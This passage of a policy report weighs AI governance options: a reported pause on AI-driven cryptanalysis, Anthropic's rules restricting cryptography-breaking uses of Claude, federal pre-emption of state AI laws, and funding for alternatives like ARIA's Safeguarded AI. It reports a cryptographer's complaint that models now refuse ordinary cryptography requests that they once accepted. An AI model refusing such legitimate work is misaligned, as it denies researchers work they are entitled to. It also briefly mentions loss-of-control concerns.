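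The NSA disputes this picture and says it works with the companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a pause so that the companies could improve their security, but the agency has not said that they did.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution in disclosing a dangerous discovery, since defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, which a pause can also do, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of companies (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but her view is standard in the field, since cryptographers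 trust a method only after many people have tried hard to break it.

Whether a pause makes anyone safer depends largely on how a hostile government is likely to learn of a flaw. Suppose a new post-quantum method has an unnoticed flaw. In this example, with invented figures, defenders need 12 months to replace the method once they know of the flaw, and a rival has a 3 per cent chance each month of finding it independently. If American companies find the flaw today, the rival has a 31 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹²) of finding it before the replacement is complete. If the companies pause for a year and then find it, the rival has 24 months, and its chance rises to 52 per cent.

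The rival might also steal the discovery from an American company, which is what officials reportedly fear. Even if the companies used their year's pause to make theft impossible, on these figures the pause would reduce the overall danger only if the chance of theft today was above about 31 per cent. Someone who thinks Chinese spies already have access to the leading laboratories might put the chance that high, but anyone who expects Chinese researchers to find the same flaws themselves soon should oppose the pause.

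Finding another flaw in older encryption would teach defenders less, because the NSA has already called for a faster move to post-quantum methods. Attackers could still use the flaw against systems that have not yet switched and against messages that spies recorded years ago. A pause on attacks against old methods is therefore easier to justify than one that also stops people from testing the replacements, on which everyone's security will soon depend.

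Anthropic's new rules for customers do not make this distinction. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), they prohibit customers from using its Claude models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, including the post-quantum replacements. Anthropic expects the rules to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions with its Opus models, but admits that they may block some legitimate work, such as designing new cryptography or research in number theory. Cryptographers are a tiny share of the company's customers, so even that small percentage could include much of their work with these models.

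Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, says models have refused ordinary requests from his colleagues that the same models would have accepted weeks earlier. He expects companies such as Google to negotiate exceptions while universities and startups get none. He has a stake in this, and his claim that the restrictions could strangle independent research is a prediction. If he is right, the strongest organisations would keep a line of research to themselves in the name of safety, which is a clear case of what Stirling fears.

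Officials can withdraw a request in a day, but even a short delay sets a developer back. One of Reuters' sources put the delay at nearly two months for Anthropic, and said some people think Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The American government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

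Some opponents of the restrictions favour free development. Castro (2026) writes in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that such limits could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed to attack. Winter and Bullock's argument partly supports each side. The companies told the government about a serious danger before the public knew, as Winter and Bullock want, but the government responded with private requests whose scope and end date nobody has published.

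Advocates of plural paths would object most to who is deciding. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so if it saw every finding first, it could use a flaw against foreign targets before telling the people whose systems were at risk. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. An elected government has a better claim to decide this than a company does, but that does not settle which part of the government should do it.

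The pause is a mixed example for advocates of early closure. It lacks most of the conditions that have helped other closures last. But if the reports are right, three fierce competitors stopped a promising line of research within months, apparently without a law requiring it. That is some evidence that an American president could halt part of AI development, though the pause is still far from a halt to frontier training, which is the companies' main business.

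### One federal rule in place of state laws

American states have passed AI laws faster than Congress has. Besides the safety laws in California and New York, states have regulated hiring software and faked political videos. Companies complain that they may have to follow fifty sets of rules. Congress can override state laws (known as pre-emption) with either a federal floor, which sets a minimum and lets states demand more, or a federal ceiling, which prevents them from going further.

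In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation without a comparable federal rule. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so the decision remains with Congress and the courts.

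On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require model evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

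The requirement of an imminent risk protects developers from an official who dislikes them, and Winter and Bullock would value that protection after the government's treatment of Anthropic. But the requirement would be hard to meet in the cases that most worry advocates of early closure. Officials might have good evidence that a model could help someone design a dangerous virus without being able to show that an attack was near. MIRI's researchers expect no clear warning before a loss of control, so on their view officials probably couldn't use this power when it was most needed.

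A federal override of state AI laws would do the most damage where states can learn from each other's results. If one state lets schools use AI tutors freely and another restricts them, researchers can compare the pupils after a few years, and other states can copy whatever worked. A single federal rule would prevent that comparison. States' records on preventing catastrophes can't be compared this way, because catastrophes are rare and their effects would cross state borders. Developers also sell much the same model everywhere, so a safety law in California affects people in Texas who had no vote on it. The argument for a single rule is therefore strongest for frontier safety and weakest for everyday uses.

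A bill based on this reasoning would override state laws only on subjects for which it set a federal standard. Precise wording is important, as Anthropic recognises in its answer. A phrase such as "laws relating to AI models" might override rules on hiring, schooling and fraud that Congress had never discussed.

Thierer has gone further and called for a moratorium on new AI regulation, which he described as a learning period. It would be one only if somebody studied the harms while it lasted, and states that cannot legislate have less reason to study them. Winter and Bullock's reasoning suggests that Congress should not remove the states' transparency laws until federal officials have at least the same information. Stirling's reasoning suggests leaving states free to try different rules wherever they can learn from one another. Advocates of early closure might welcome a single national rule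 if it were strict, since no state can negotiate a treaty with China. A weak national rule would be worse for them than none, because it would stop states from doing more.

The choice depends mainly on whether Congress would correct a mistake. If it could amend the law within months, a single rule would be easy to fix, and companies would benefit from knowing what applied. But its record suggests that a poor rule could last for many years. A sunset clause, under which the override expires unless Congress renews it, would help. Companies would dislike the uncertainty as the expiry date approached, but they would have several years of uniform rules first.

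### Paying for alternatives

The other four decisions are mostly about whether to restrain something. A government can also add options by paying for kinds of AI that companies neglect, and several have tried this. The evidence that AI research stopped broadening in the late 2010s is a reason to consider it.

| Programme | Sum | What it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992 | More than ¥50 billion, about $400 million at the time | Computers built to run programs written in formal logic |
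| AI Next, announced by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2018 | More than $2 billion over several years, including existing programmes | Systems that can explain themselves and adapt to new situations |
| Safeguarded AI, from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | £59 million | AI whose actions come with mathematical guarantees of safety |
| Scaling Compute, also from ARIA | £42 million | Much cheaper computing hardware for AI |

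These sums are hard to compare, and not all of them fund a different path. Cheaper hardware could help researchers outside the big companies, but it could equally help those companies train larger models of the usual kind. The DARPA total covers many projects, some of which improve deep learning rather than replace it.

Safeguarded AI is the closest to what advocates of plural paths have in mind, because it is meant to make AI controllable in a different way. For an AI system that manages an electricity grid, researchers would first write a mathematical model of the grid, then state which outcomes are unacceptable, such as a blackout in a hospital. The AI system must supply a proof that its plan keeps the probability of such outcomes below a set limit, and a separate program checks the proof. Operators would not have to understand the neural network that produced the plan, but they would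 have to trust the model of the grid, because a proof is worthless if the model leaves out something important. A good enough model of a grid is much easier to imagine than one of everything a general-purpose assistant might do.

The programme's budget is also small, less than a tenth of what the largest single training run may soon cost, but it could still be useful. From 2004, when neural networks were out of fashion, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from government, gave modest support to a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Deep learning grew partly out of their work. Small grants kept the research going until there was enough data and the hardware was fast enough, and private money then funded its further development.

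Japan's experience is less encouraging. The Fifth Generation project produced working machines and trained many researchers, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people wanted its specialised ones. The government had made a large investment in one alternative that looked promising in 1982. A funder with the same worry today could proceed in stages, as Collingridge would probably have advised. It might give ten unusual approaches £5 million each, then give the best two another £50 million each. This would cost £150 million, against £550 million to take all ten to the second stage, and the funder would not have to choose the best two at the start. It would have to stop eight projects, though, which public bodies often find difficult.

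Stirling would support such a programme most strongly, provided that people outside the AI industry helped choose what counted as promising. Thierer would doubt that officials can choose well, though grants interfere with developers much less than licences do. Winter and Bullock would see a method that was easier to control as a very valuable option for governments to have in reserve. MIRI's researchers might welcome work on safer approaches, but not on any that made superintelligence cheaper to build.

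The case for funding neglected approaches still depends on whether any of them could become both capable and easier to control. Paying to find out is much like the economists' limited trial, because a funder can lose no more money than the grant. But the work could do wider harm if it revealed a cheap route to very powerful AI, since nobody could make that secret again after publication. Funders should therefore ask about that danger before they pay for the work.

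### Questions for a decision-maker

Someone who has to make a decision of this kind should be able to answer six questions:

1. Which options does the decision keep open, and who will hold them? A published model gives options to its users and takes them from the government.
2. If the decision turns out to be wrong, who can reverse it, and how quickly? OpenAI could replace a cancelled model within weeks, but Congress may leave a bad law in place for years.
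3. What will anyone learn during a delay, and who is doing the work? A pause in code-breaking research may stop the people who would have found the next flaw.
4. What can other people already do? Withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is free to download.
5. Who judges the evidence, and what do they gain from a particular answer? This applies to an intelligence agency that uses flaws in encryption as much as to a company that tests its own product.
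6. What finding would change the decision, and when will someone look for it?
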